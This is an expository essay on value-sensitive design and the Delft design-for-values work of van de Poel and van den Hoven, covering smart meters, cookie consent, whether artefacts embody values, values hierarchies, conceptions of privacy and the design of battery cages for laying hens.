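# Value-Sensitive Design and Conflicts Between Values in Technology: The Work of van de Poel and van den Hoven

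## What value-sensitive design is and how it came to Delft

Value-sensitive design is an approach to technology in which designers consider moral values such as privacy, safety and fairness throughout their work, alongside cost, speed and reliability. Batya Friedman, a researcher in human-computer interaction, developed it with colleagues in the United States in the 1990s. At Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, the philosophers Jeroen van den Hoven and Ibo van de Poel made it part of a wider programme called design for values.

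The electricity meter illustrates the choices they have in mind. A "smart" meter sends its readings to the electricity companies by itself, and somebody has to decide how often. Frequent readings help the companies predict and flatten peaks in demand, but they also reveal a good deal about what goes on inside a house. Jeroen van den Hoven (2017), in *Ethics for the Digital Age*, describes a meter that could take a reading every seven seconds, which with some effort could help identify what film a household had watched. An engineer who sets the interval therefore also determines how much of people's private lives a company can see, whether or not anyone has raised the question.

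It came up late in the Netherlands. Ligtvoet, van de Kaa and colleagues (2014) reconstruct the history in *Stakeholder values and platform wars*. A government-commissioned study in 2005 estimated the net gain from smart meters at 1.2 billion euros, with citizens benefiting most, but the accompanying consultation hardly involved consumers. The 2008 bills would have made the meter compulsory and refusing it an economic offence. The lower house passed them, but in 2009 the Senate objected to the compulsion and the weak protection of privacy. A voluntary version became law only in 2011. In the trial roll-out that followed, 2 to 3 per cent of about 400,000 households refused the meter.

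Van den Hoven concludes that the engineers should have treated privacy as a requirement from the beginning, on a level with storage capacity or bandwidth, and that this would probably have prevented the trouble. He points to work from 2011 on metering with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stay encrypted. The delay is well documented, but his claim about better engineering is harder to support. Much of what changed before 2011 was the law, so a designer concerned with privacy in 2005 would have had to consider the statute as well as the device. *Opt-in, now that's clever!*, by the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman, reports that the new act dropped the obligation, restricted continuous reading and let people who moved into a house with a smart meter have it switched off "administratively". Hoepman doubted that this did much for privacy.

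### Friedman's approach

Accounts differ on when value-sensitive design began. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, trace the method's roots to a 1992 paper on human agency and computer systems by Friedman and the psychologist Peter Kahn, and date the first use of the name to 1996. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, places the beginning in the 1980s, and van den Hoven traces the general idea to computer science at Stanford in the 1970s.

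The gap that Friedman wanted to fill is less disputed. Personal computers and the web were bringing computing from universities and large companies into ordinary homes. Moral philosophers were analysing the problems this raised, and social scientists were studying what computers did to organisations, but neither group gave designers much guidance. Two other communities did design with values in mind. One built tools for cooperation at work, and the other, the mostly Scandinavian participatory design movement, gave workers a say in the systems they would have to use. But both kept largely to the workplace, and Friedman wanted a method for any value in any setting. She and her colleagues considered names such as "value-based design" but dropped them because they seemed to imply that values would dominate every technical consideration.

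In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning describe the method as a combination of three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, the designers work out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and what each value means. In an empirical investigation, they study people through interviews, surveys, experiments or measurements. In a technical investigation, they study the technology itself, either to see how an existing mechanism helps or hinders a value or to build a new one that supports it.

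Their simplest example is the browser cookie, a small file that a website stores on a visitor's computer and can read later. Friedman and colleagues, including the computer scientist Edward Felten, asked how a browser could let its users give informed consent to cookies. They first analysed the concept of informed consent, drawing on the ethics of research with human subjects. They divided "informed" into disclosure (the user gets accurate information about likely benefits and harms) and comprehension (the user understands it). They divided "consent" into voluntariness, competence and agreement, which includes the chance to withdraw later.

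They used these five criteria to assess successive versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer from 1995 to 1999. The browsers had improved by making cookies more visible and giving users more ways to decline them. But neither browser showed users what harm or benefit a particular cookie might bring, and in 1999, as in 1995, the default setting was to accept every cookie without notifying the user.

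The team then rebuilt part of the Mozilla browser. A sidebar showed each new cookie as it arrived, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise, and clicking the entry opened a tool for managing it. While testing this on users, the team found that people who face too many requests grow numb to them, or accept and decline by rote, and their consent then means little. Their original definition of consent had missed this, so they added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. Friedman and colleagues insist on going back and forth between the investigations because a finding about users can change the definition of a value, as this one did. They offer the project as a proof of concept and give no figures on how much better users of the new browser understood their cookies.

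A second project shows why it matters whom the designers study. Kahn, Friedman and colleagues covered an office window with a large screen that showed the same view live, and compared it with the real window and with a blank covering. In the early results, people looked at the screen as often as at the real window, but the window relieved mild stress more when they looked for thirty seconds or more. The people in the office are *direct stakeholders*, those who use a technology or its output. The camera also filmed everyone who crossed the plaza outside. These passers-by are *indirect stakeholders*, people affected by a technology they do not use. The researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men worried about their privacy, whether the picture went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, and to one viewer or to millions. If the team had asked only the office workers, it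 would have learned about health, mood and creativity but might well have missed the concerns about privacy.

The Dutch consultation of 2005 had neglected even the people who would have the meter in their homes. A Delft group under van den Hoven later did some of the missing empirical work, with partners including Siemens, the Dutch standards institute and the consumers' union. *Privacy determines whether new technology is accepted in the home* (2014) reports that privacy mattered most to acceptance of the smart meter, followed by active consent to passing on data and then the correctness of the data. For the closely related home energy management system, privacy came third, after efficiency and ease of use. A ranking of values for one device evidently cannot be carried over to a similar one. Households might also rank the values differently, since Ligtvoet and colleagues, in their study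 of the same two products, had experts do the ranking.

### What Delft added

Philip Brey (2009), a philosopher of technology, classed value-sensitive design as an approach within computer science and explicitly not within ethics. In *Values, Design and Information Technology*, van den Hoven instead treats it as a way of doing ethics. He describes it as "front loading", which means moving moral thinking from the end of a project, where the only options are to approve or condemn, to the start.

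Van den Hoven, born in 1957, is professor of ethics and technology at Delft and came to the subject from the ethics of information technology. He uses the history of moral philosophy to argue for a turn to design. In the early twentieth century, moral philosophers in the English-speaking world wrote mainly about the meaning of words such as "good" and "ought". From the 1960s, many turned to practical questions such as war, abortion and civil rights. In *Designing in Ethics*, van den Hoven calls the third phase the "design turn in applied ethics". It starts from dissatisfaction with how applied ethicists took the options as given and asked whether someone should choose A or B. He wants them also to ask how to create an option C that meets all the moral requirements, so that nobody has to choose between A and B.

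In one of van den Hoven's examples, many people each tip a little waste into a river that supplies drinking water. Together they do great harm, although no single act does, and it is hard to say whom to blame. A law that makes each person answerable for polluting changes this, as does affordable water treatment, so "design" here covers institutions as well as machines. Van den Hoven does not think that design replaces moral analysis, since somebody still has to judge whether C is better.

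Van de Poel, born in 1966 and also professor of ethics and technology at Delft, works on the ethics of engineering and technological risk. His work took the programme further from its origins in software. Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that the great majority of early projects in value-sensitive design concerned information technology. The exceptions they list include studies of wind parks and studies of wastewater treatment that van de Poel co-authored. They leave open whether the method needs changes for such technologies.

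Van den Hoven, Vermaas and van de Poel (2015) edited the *Handbook of ethics, values, and technological design*, which collects this broader work by value and by field of application. Contact with Friedman's group continued through workshops that van den Hoven organised with her in Aarhus in 2015 and in Leiden in 2016. Friedman and Hendry credit him with leading the introduction of the approach in Europe.

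Van de Poel uses "design for values" as an umbrella term for approaches that share three features: they focus on morally important values, they address those values before the product exists, and they do so systematically throughout the design process. Value-sensitive design is one such approach, and privacy-by-design, which deals with a single value, is another.

The information-systems scholar Sarah Spiekermann developed value-based engineering, which also belongs to this family. It rests on IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that gives organisations a fixed procedure for turning ethical concerns into system requirements. Its users look for values with the help of utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics, whereas Friedman and Hendry decline to prescribe any moral theory.

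The two groups also differ over what a value is. For Friedman and Hendry, values are what people find important in their lives, with an emphasis on ethics. Van de Poel accepts this as a rough description, but he objects that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender, and that does not make discrimination valuable. He takes a value to be what there is reason to regard as good, rather than what someone happens to want. Designers therefore cannot simply take their values from survey answers. They have to examine the answers and perhaps add values that nobody mentioned, and critics can object that the programme has no ethical theory for doing this.

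### The four phases of a design process

Values in this sense are too general to build from, so the Delft programme uses two further terms. A *norm* is a rule for respecting or promoting a value in a given context. A *design requirement* is a concrete, checkable demand on the design, made for the sake of a norm. For the smart meter, privacy is a value. A norm could be that no company may track a household's daily routine without its consent, and a design requirement could be that the meter sends the supplier one total every two months unless the household chooses otherwise. Van de Poel arranges the three levels in a diagram he calls a values hierarchy.

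Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, divide the design process into four phases. Their version is meant for artificial intelligence, but the sequence would suit most products. They illustrate it with Corona Datenspende, an app that the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's federal disease control agency, introduced in April 2020. They treat it as a contact-tracing app, though by their own description it collected volunteers' heart rate, sleep, physical activity and postcode to map the spread of the virus.

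The first step is *context analysis*, in which the designers study the setting, the people involved and the reasons for building anything at all. Here the setting was a pandemic in which public health conflicted with the wish to reopen the economy.

The second phase is *value identification*, and Umbrello and van de Poel draw values from three sources. Some are values that the technology should promote, in this case health. Others are values that it must respect whatever its purpose, and for these they use a European expert group's list for AI: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The rest emerge from the context. Critics feared, for example, that employers might require staff to use the app, so that its use would not really be voluntary. Sixty Dutch scientists and experts warned their government that a tracing app could give people a false sense of security and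 make them careless about keeping their distance.

In the third phase, *formulating design requirements*, a value to promote usually becomes a criterion that the design should meet as far as possible, while a value to respect becomes a limit that every acceptable design must stay within. Requirements for privacy might include pseudonyms instead of names, storage on the user's own phone and automatic deletion after a set time.

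The last phase is *prototyping*. The designers build trial versions and test them for effects on behaviour as well as technical faults, because they can't learn from a data-storage requirement whether people with the app become careless. Umbrello and van de Poel recommend a series of increasingly large trials, much like those for a new drug. The German app went straight into use. Umbrello and van de Poel applied the four phases to it only afterwards, so the example shows how the method would have sorted the questions, but it is not evidence that the app would have turned out better.

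The phases form a cycle because designers cannot know enough on the first pass. Van den Hoven cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that early in a technology's development designers have plenty of freedom to change it but know little about its effects, and by the time they know more, they have lost most of that freedom. Small trials provide some of this information earlier. If a trial shows that the design fails to serve the intended value, or affects a value that nobody had considered, the designers return to the earlier phases and revise the requirements. Umbrello and van de Poel extend the cycle over the whole life of an AI system, since a system that keeps learning can acquire features, such as a bias against some group, that its designers neither intended nor foresaw.

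## How a technology can carry a value

A trial can reveal that a design fails to serve its intended value only if designs can serve values independently of how people use them. Many people deny that designs can do this. They argue that a knife can kill someone or peel an orange, but is itself neither good nor bad. If they are right, engineers can make useful things but cannot build safety or privacy into them.

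Van de Poel and Kroes (2014), in *Can technology embody values?*, defend the opposite view. Their reasoning, with one further premise that the programme needs if it is to be worth the effort, runs as follows:

1. A thing is valuable only if there are reasons to respond to it favourably, and those reasons come from the thing itself.
2. The designed properties of some artefacts supply such reasons, whatever an individual user does with them.
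3. An artefact embodies a value when it can serve that value because its designers made it to do so.
4. People are more likely to realise a value in practice if the artefact they use embodies it.

If all four hold, designers can put values into technology and have good reason to try.

### What makes something a value

Friedman and Hendry define values as what people find important, while van de Poel defines them as what there is reason to regard as good. Which definition designers follow matters in practice. Suppose a landlord orders software that rejects applicants of a certain race, and it works as ordered. On Friedman and Hendry's definition, the software carries one of the landlord's values. On van de Poel's, it carries a disvalue, and there is reason to object to it even if every landlord who buys it is satisfied. Friedman and Hendry would presumably object too, given their focus on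 ethics, but their wording does not rule out counting the landlord's preference as a value.

In *Ethics and technology design*, Albrechtslund (2007) asked whether designers could use value-sensitive design to put the ethics of Nazi Germany into practice. He wrote that its inventors plainly did not intend this, but he found nothing in the method to prevent it. Van de Poel's definition does prevent it, at least in principle, because it does not count something as valuable merely because the Nazis prized it. But the definition offers no test for telling good reasons from bad ones, so designers still have to settle that by argument in each case.

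Premise 1 also requires the reasons to come from the thing itself. Someone who has promised to hand over a vase tomorrow has a reason to guard it tonight, but that reason comes from the promise, and the vase may be worthless. Van de Poel and Kroes therefore hold that a thing has no value if there is no reason to admire, protect, use or otherwise favour it, but that where there is such a reason, one still has to ask where it comes from.

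Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech who defends the neutrality of technology, starts from a different definition. In *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014), he argues that holding a value means endorsing a state of affairs in a way that moves one to act. Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, objects that this comes close to assuming that technology is neutral, since bridges and knives endorse nothing. He adds that a person can value excellence in archery without any urge to practise or watch it. Miller prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others, which leaves open whether objects can carry values. Much of the dispute over neutrality depends on which definition is used.

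### Dikes, knives and speed bumps

Everyone in the debate accepts that artefacts are useful. A knife is good for cutting, and philosophers call this *instrumental* value, the value of a thing as a means to something else. Van de Poel and Kroes doubt that instrumental value is really a value, because a knife's sharpness gives someone a reason to use it only if that person has a reason to cut, and merely wanting to cut something is not yet a reason. They ask whether an artefact can have *final* value, or value for its own sake.

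An artefact could hardly have final value in isolation, because it is a physical object with a function, and it has that function only because of what people intend or do. But final value can depend on relations. A mother's wedding ring may be precious for its own sake, although an identical ring in a shop is not. Van de Poel and Kroes call this *extrinsic final value*. The ring example doesn't help designers, since the ring's value comes from who wore it, so van de Poel and Kroes look for cases in which designed properties generate the value.

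Their main example is a sea dike. Its function is to keep the land behind it from flooding, and engineers base the legal norms and design requirements for dikes on the value of safety. The dike's function and this value almost coincide. A bread knife, by contrast, may contribute to someone's health through the bread it cuts, but health is not part of its function. A speed bump is like the dike because it exists for the sake of traffic safety, and a driver who races over it for the thrill responds to it wrongly.

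Van de Poel and Kroes accept that racing over the bump might be right on a racetrack. They separate the designed features that generate a value from the wider circumstances that allow the value to come about or prevent it, and they count the racetrack among those circumstances.

A sceptic can grant all of this and still say that only the safety of the people behind the dike is good for its own sake, and that the dike is a means to it. This is the weakest point in the argument, because a function can be hard to separate from the value it serves without the object itself having final value. The examples do support a more modest claim, which may be all that designers need: some reasons to approve of a dike come from how engineers built it, and not from what any one person does with it.

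### The case for neutrality

Pitt thinks values enter every engineering decision, and that for this reason nobody can pick out the value in a finished product. Values guide the managers who decide to answer a call for bids, the design team that argues over proposals, the client who changes the winning design, and the people who make later choices in production and marketing. The F-16 fighter jet can thrill the crowd when it flies over football games at Pitt's university, but it can also kill, and people decide which it will do. Pitt also argues that even if such an object did contain values, there would be too many to tell apart, so saying that it contains them would be of little use.

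Pitt also asks where the value is supposed to be. The blueprint of an overpass gives both its height above the road and the depth of its roadbed. He sees no principled way to call one of these numbers a human value and the other a mere measurement.

Miller replies that a value can be present without being easy to see. High bars between the seats of a city bench keep homeless people from lying down on it, and most passers-by never notice. He also thinks that people can often identify the value, and he proposes a test. An artefact embodies a value if it needs certain physical features to perform a value-laden function effectively and there is no other reasonable justification for those features. The test gives Pitt a principled way to single out the number on the blueprint that makes no sense without the value. It also works when many people are involved, because it depends on what justifies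 the feature and not on what each of them had in mind. But the test is strict, since most features have several reasonable justifications, and the most famous example in the field may not pass it.

That example comes from the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 about the low overpasses on the parkways to Long Island, New York. As Doorn (2021) retells it in *Value-sensitive design practices for frugal innovations*, the planner Robert Moses had some 200 of them built too low for buses. People without cars, who were usually poor and often belonged to racial minorities, could not reach the beach as a result. The claim that Moses had a racial motive goes back to his biographer, Robert Caro.

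In 1999, Bernward Joerges rejected Winner's version as historically incorrect, and Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper also disputed it. Critics doubt that Moses kept the bridges low out of racism, since he may have had other reasons. They also doubt that the bridges cut the beaches off from public transport. Van de Poel and Kroes, like Miller, accept the story only for the sake of argument. It illustrates how a bridge could carry a disvalue, but it is poor evidence that these bridges did.

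### Intended, embodied and realised value

Van de Poel and Kroes set two conditions for an artefact to embody a value, and the doubts about Moses's motive and about the buses each concern one of them. The artefact's designed properties must have the potential to contribute to the value in appropriate circumstances, and they must have this potential because someone designed the artefact for that value. If Moses had no racist aim, the bridges do not embody racism, however many people they kept from the beach. Nor do they embody it if he had that aim but buses could get there anyway. A badly made pacemaker also fails the first condition, because it is more likely to end lives than to save them, even though its makers meant it to save them.

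In 2014 van de Poel and Kroes presented these conditions as sufficient and left open whether they were also necessary. By 2020 van de Poel was treating them as necessary. Only the later view implies that a technology cannot embody a value, or a disvalue, that nobody intended.

The account distinguishes three easily confused values. The *intended* value is the one designers aim for. The *realised* value is the one that comes about in practice. The *embodied* value is the one the artefact would deliver if people used it properly. Neither intended nor realised value is enough for judging a design, because a well-intended product can be useless, and one crash in freak circumstances does not make a self-driving car's design unsafe.

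Van de Poel and Kroes take their standard for using an artefact "properly" from the philosophers Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas, who hold that whoever designs an artefact also designs a *use plan*, a series of actions through which the user can reach some goal with it. Use is proper when it follows this plan. Engineers can therefore have people use a prototype according to its plan and observe which value results. This test does not always give a single answer, because the same proper use may lead to different values in different places. Van de Poel conceded in 2024 that there were still no good methods for validating that a design embeds the values its makers intended.

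Friedman's group, for example, put a screen over an office window to show the live view outside. They wanted to give people in windowless offices the benefits of a view of nature, so the intended value was well-being. According to Albrechtslund's summary of the findings, the screen was better than a blank wall but not as good as a real window, so the embodied value was only part of the well-being that a window brings. The camera also filmed everyone who crossed the plaza. If an office worker stored the pictures and zoomed in on faces, the realised values would include a little well-being indoors and a loss of privacy outdoors that the designers did not intend.

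The method's website, *About VSD*, also distinguishes between the values of designers, the values that a technology explicitly supports and the values of stakeholders. It sorts values mainly by who holds them. The Delft distinction follows one value from design into use, so it is better suited to finding the stage at which that value was lost.

### Klenk's alternative

Van de Poel's account seems lenient toward the office screen. The camera films the plaza even when everyone follows the use plan, but on his account the screen does not embody a disvalue of surveillance, because nobody designed it for spying.

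The philosopher Michael Klenk wants to explain how artefacts embody values without referring to their designers' intentions. Those intentions are hard to recover from a finished object. A maker may have chosen wood because it was cheap, local or pleasant to touch. Written records are of limited help. If values depend on intentions and a second manufacturer copies a product exactly but for different reasons, the two physically identical products may embody different values. When members of a design team disagree, it is unclear whose intentions count. Klenk also objects that, on the intention-based view, an artefact receives its value when it is made and can afterwards only lose it, although people keep finding new purposes for old things.

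His own account, from 2021, begins with *affordances*. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word for what an environment offers an animal, and designers now use it for the actions an object makes possible. A knee-high surface affords sitting, even if no one ever sits on it. The affordance depends on the person as well as the object, because a child's knees are lower than an adult's.

According to Klenk, an artefact embodies a value if and only if it gives some group of people, in certain conditions, an ability to which there is reason to respond positively. If there is reason to respond negatively, it embodies a disvalue. An AK-47 makes killing easy, so it embodies a disvalue whatever its makers intended, even if nobody ever fires it. The office screen gives people the ability to watch strangers unobserved. Designers can discover this by studying the screen and the people around it, without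 reconstructing anyone's motives. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, also finds shortcomings in the account based on designed properties and sides with Klenk.

Affordances are a difficult basis for assigning values because every object has so many of them. Even a spoon can be used to kill. Klenk therefore grades affordances by how many people would gain the ability, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. By this measure, a spoon carries almost no disvalue. But Klenk has no independent definition of "normal" and expects people to rely on a tacit one that suits their practical interests. Van de Poel objects that, without intentions, even a bread knife embodies killing. Grading weakens this objection but doesn't remove it, since a bread knife is much more dangerous than a spoon.

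Van de Poel argues that an artefact's values can change after it is first designed, in reply to the objection that his account fixes them at that point. Users who find a new way of using an artefact, and teach it to others, have designed a new use plan. He counts the use plan as part of the artefact, so the same physical object can come to embody a different value.

He treats unintended harm differently. His example is a recommender system, software that picks what people see online. Its makers built it to serve customers, but it keeps drawing them into echo chambers. Once the harm is systematic, he argues, the makers acquire a duty to design against it. Until they do, the system fails to embody a positive value, but it does not embody a negative one. This rightly places the duty on the makers, but the people in the echo chambers will find the distinction hard to appreciate.

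Which account is better depends on the question. A team looking for harms it has not thought of should ask what its product enables people to do. Finding out whether a company built in the privacy it promised also requires knowing what its designers were trying to do. Klenk grants that the accounts are compatible, and van de Poel's 2024 overview mentions both as explanations of why embedded values are more likely to be realised.

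### Does use decide everything?

Premise 4 and Albrechtslund's main objection both concern whether these values are in fact more likely to be realised. He thinks that value-sensitive design tacitly assumes people will use a carefully designed technology as its designers intended, and he calls this the "positivist problem". For example, he says the telephone began as an aid for people with impaired hearing, and no designer could have foreseen how people would come to use it.

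Albrechtslund also draws on *multistability*, the philosopher Don Ihde's idea that a technology has no essence apart from the contexts in which people use it. Friedman and her colleagues had written that a screwdriver is well suited to turning screws and makes a poor ladle or pillow. Albrechtslund answers that campers use screwdrivers as tent pegs, attackers use them as weapons and painters use them to scratch a canvas. Designers can anticipate some of these uses but not all of them, and a method that hides this may do harm, because users and legislators who believe that a product has been certified as ethical may stop examining it.

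Van de Poel replies that this is partly true, since design choices do not fully determine how people use a thing or which values they realise with it. But the choices do determine which actions are open to users, and so make some values easier to realise and others harder.

The reply succeeds against the claim that use alone settles the matter, and Albrechtslund's own advice supports the reply. To limit the privacy problem with the office screen, he suggests removing the ability to store pictures and zoom in. That design choice would rule out some uses whatever people wanted. He also says that he is not rejecting ethical design. His objection still limits what designers can promise. They can change the odds that people will realise a value, but by how much is an empirical question that neither side answers with figures.

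### Systems that contain artificial agents

Software that learns changes after it is built, whereas a dike changes only through wear. In 2020 van de Poel extended his account to such software. He treats it as part of a *sociotechnical system*, one that depends on human behaviour and social institutions as well as hardware. Traditional sociotechnical systems consist of artefacts, people and institutions. AI systems also contain artificial agents and technical norms. The agents are programs or robots that act autonomously, interact with their surroundings and adapt, and the norms are rules in code that regulate what the agents do.

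| Part of the system | When it embodies a value |
|---|---|
| Artefact | Its designers made it for the value, and proper use therefore serves the value |
| Institution (a social rule) | People made the rule for the value, and the value results when everyone concerned follows it |
| Human agent | Never: people hold values and can embed them in other things |
| Artificial agent | Its designers made it for the value, and it still serves the value after adapting |
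| Technical norm | Its designers wrote it for the value, and carrying it out serves the value |

The Dutch rule that drivers keep to the right or pay a fine is an institution that embodies traffic safety. Rules that hardly anyone follows, called empty institutions, may embody a value without achieving it in practice, much like an artefact that people misuse.

Van de Poel thinks it would be a category mistake to say that a human being embodies a value, because nobody designed that person. An artificial agent can embody values, but it cannot embed them in anything else because, unlike a person, it has no intentions. So if one program writes another, any value embodied in the second must come from the people behind the first. This part of the account depends heavily on van de Poel's list of what separates people from artificial agents, and he expects any such list to be controversial.

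An artificial agent that can adapt may keep serving a value in circumstances its designers never imagined. It may also change until it no longer serves that value, which van de Poel calls *disembodying* the value. Umbrello and van de Poel give this as one of two reasons why machine learning calls for a modified method. The other is that people may not understand how a system learns what it learns. In *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, van de Poel adds that AI systems are harder to control than traditional ones and more prone to unintended effects.

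An agent's risk of losing its values depends on how its designers put them there. Some agents simply behave in line with a value because of how people programmed them. Others represent values explicitly and reason about them, which might help them keep a value as they learn. But if designers leave such an agent to pick up its values from its surroundings, it embodies none at the start and may learn bad ones.

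The whole system raises a further problem, because usually nobody designed it. Hospitals, power grids and welfare offices grow piece by piece. Van de Poel therefore relaxes the condition about intention, so that a system embodies a value if it serves that value because of the components people designed for that purpose. Not every part has to embody the value, and the people involved need not personally hold it. Redesigning a few parts may be enough to embed a value in an existing system. He considers institutions good candidates for redesign because they hold a system together. He also thinks researchers have concentrated too much on building ethics into artificial agents and neglected the technical norms that govern them. Designers could make some of those norms impossible for the system to change.

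The relaxed condition makes the account usable, but it also makes it easy for a system to count as embodying a value. Whether a system serves a value depends on what happens when people and artificial agents follow the relevant rules. An office whose rules require a careful human check of every automated decision could therefore count as embodying fairness, even if its overworked staff approve whatever the computer proposes. The realised value would then be very different from the embodied one. Van de Poel proposes monitoring what the system does in practice and continuing to redesign it, under human supervision.

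## Turning a value into design requirements

In *Translating values into design requirements* (2013), van de Poel explains how designers turn a value into a requirement and how other people can find where the designers went wrong. He uses the values hierarchy, a three-level diagram of values, norms and design requirements. Someone who requires a human to check every automated decision, for example, has judged that fairness calls for such a check. That judgement is poor if the check is done by overworked staff who approve whatever the computer proposes.

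### Up and down the hierarchy

To read the hierarchy upwards, one asks why the designers pursue a given requirement. In the smart-meter example, they limit the readings to one total every two months so that the supplier cannot track a household's routine, and they prevent the tracking for the sake of privacy. The questions end at a value that people pursue for its own sake. The relation runs in only one direction, since designers do not protect privacy for the sake of sending two-monthly totals.

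The value justifies the norm, and the norm justifies the requirement. But van de Poel holds that a justified value does not automatically justify the norms and requirements derived from it. People can agree that privacy matters and still reject two-monthly totals as a poor way to protect it.

We can't deduce the value from the requirement either. A supplier might want fewer readings only because storing them costs money. Likewise, critics still disagree about why Moses built his overpasses so low, even though anyone can measure their height.

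Van de Poel calls reading downwards "specification" and divides it into two steps. First, the designers turn the value into norms, moving from a claim about what is good to claims about what someone should do. The norms have to be an appropriate response to the value, and together they have to be sufficient. A hospital that responds to the value of privacy by advertising how much it cares about patients has not responded appropriately. Locking the filing cabinets is appropriate but insufficient if copies of the files are on an open server.

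Next, the designers turn the norms into requirements. *Designing for Values*, a university textbook chapter, gives the norm that a bridge should hold five times its expected load. Several bridge designs could meet this norm, so engineers cannot derive the thickness of a beam from it alone. They also need to know the materials and the site, and then choose a design. Requirements also depend on context, since a distance that is safe for a military drone over empty country might be dangerous for hundreds of drones flying in formation over a full stadium.

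In practice, designers work in both directions between values and requirements. A team may start with a requirement copied from an earlier product, ask what it was for, and find a value that nobody had mentioned. It can then derive other requirements from that value.

### Three conceptions of privacy, three designs

Before designers can specify a value, they need some idea of what it means. Van de Poel calls clarifying that meaning *conceptualisation*. It is largely independent of the particular case, whereas specification depends on detailed knowledge of it. Designers can easily do both at once without noticing. For example, an architect who translates beauty into the norm that a building should follow the classical tradition has already assumed a particular conception of beauty.

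Van de Poel illustrates the difference with informational privacy, which concerns data about people. He finds at least three conceptions of it in the moral and legal literature and applies each to the design of a health app. Such an app might record its users' blood pressure.

On the first conception, privacy is secrecy. A person has privacy about some information as long as others do not know it. The app should then collect only the personal data it needs for its main functions. Where possible, it should store the readings anonymously and delete them after some time.

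Others understand privacy as people's control over what information they share, with whom and for what purpose. This idea underlies the requirement of informed consent in the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. An app based on this idea can hold a lot of data, but it needs an interface where users can choose who sees their readings and change their choices later, and a database that records those choices.

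The third conception comes from the computer ethicist Helen Nissenbaum, who calls it *contextual integrity*. On this view, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the context it came from. Most people accept that their doctor sees their medical data, for example, but would object if their employer did. The designers must therefore identify those norms before they build the app, and then include rules about which data may go to whom.

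Suppose an employer asks for the readings and the user freely agrees. The three apps would treat this differently. If privacy means control, the user has exercised it. If it means secrecy, the user has given some of it up, perhaps for a good reason. If it means contextual integrity, the transfer breaks the usual norm for medical data, and the app might block it even though the user agreed.

A design team can settle what a value means without realising it. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's account of a lecture by van de Poel, quotes Nissenbaum on a hospital that wants its patient records system to protect privacy. The designers might decide that only authorised staff may open particular fields of a record. A philosophical critic could answer that privacy is control over information about oneself, so by default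 only the patient should have access. The designers would have worked out the details of staff access before anyone had asked whether staff should have access by default.

A team can compare conceptions of privacy by asking how clearly each one shows why privacy is worth having. When asked at the lecture how to argue that privacy matters at all, van de Poel replied that one has to refer to other values, and that privacy is arguably a precondition for moral autonomy. Autonomy seems to favour conceiving of privacy as control. But an employee whose boss asks for medical data may not feel free to refuse, and a fixed rule against the transfer might then protect autonomy better than a consent screen would. Appealing to autonomy therefore narrows the choice of conception without quite settling it.

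### When a requirement is adequate

For specification, van de Poel draws on the philosopher Henry Richardson, who says one can make a norm more specific by adding information about its scope (where and when it applies), its aim, or the means to that aim. In van de Poel's example of a chemical plant, the general value is safety, and the requirement is to minimise the probability of fatal accidents (the aim) when operators run the plant appropriately (the scope) by adding redundant safety valves (the means). A requirement may specify only one or two of these.

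He also adopts a test from Richardson, under which a requirement is adequate only if every design that counts as meeting it also counts as meeting the value.

The requirement for the chemical plant can fail this test, because safety includes freedom from injury as well as from death. Suppose the engineers change the process so that explosions become rarer, but small acid leaks that burn workers without killing them become common. The plant now meets the requirement better than before but is not safe. Van de Poel adds that the requirement may still be adequate if statistics for this type of plant show that fatal and non-fatal accidents always rise and fall together. Otherwise, the designers may have to add a requirement about injuries.

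The requirement's scope is equally suspect. If it covers only appropriate operation, a plant that is safe only as long as nobody makes a mistake would meet it, but few people living nearby would be reassured.

The discussion after van de Poel's lecture included an example about light bulbs. Engineers who wanted to promote sustainability made bulbs that use less electricity, and people responded by installing more lamps in more places. Each bulb met its requirement, but sustainability improved less than the engineers had expected. Inspecting the bulbs would not have revealed the problem, because it came from a wrong assumption about the people who buy them.

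Although the test excludes requirements that bad designs can meet, it can still accept requirements that rule out good designs. For example, an engineer might replace the dangerous chemical with a harmless one and build a plant that doesn't need redundant valves. The plant would be safer, but it would violate the requirement to have them. Designers therefore have a reason to leave the means open for as long as they can.

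Several specifications of a value usually pass the test, so designers can sometimes remove a conflict by replacing one with another, which van de Poel calls respecification. The test also assumes a particular conception of the value, so it won't detect a mistake in that conception. For example, a consent screen passes if privacy means control over personal information, but fails if it means secrecy.

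### Housing for laying hens

The main case in the 2013 chapter is the battery cage, the wire cage in which egg producers keep laying hens. Its designers at first aimed for economic efficiency, and their requirements concerned the number of eggs per hen and how efficiently the hens turned feed into eggs. Later, other values gained importance, including environmental sustainability, farmers' well-being, and the hens' health and welfare.

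A cage builder cannot work out a cage's dimensions from the value of animal welfare alone. Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural surroundings, made the value more specific by identifying what they called the ethological needs of chickens. These needs led to norms that a hen should have enough living space, a nest to lay in, freedom to scratch and take dust baths, and a perch to rest on. Governments then translated the norms into requirements that an inspector can check.

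In his lecture, van de Poel gave a minimum living space of 450 square centimetres of floor per hen, with a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65 per cent of the area. These figures correspond to European rules of the 1980s. Directive 1999/74/EC, the European Union's law on laying hens, raised the minimum for conventional cages to 550 square centimetres and banned such cages from 2012. The directive still allowed "enriched" or "furnished" cages, as Eurogroup for Animals' *Optimising Laying Hens Welfare* (2021) notes.

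| Norm | European rules of the 1980s | Enriched cages under the 1999 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Enough living space | 450 cm² per hen; 40 cm high over at least 65% of the area | 750 cm² per hen, of which 600 cm² usable, with 45 cm of headroom |
| A nest to lay in | None | A nest |
| Freedom to scratch and take dust baths | None | Litter that allows pecking and scratching |
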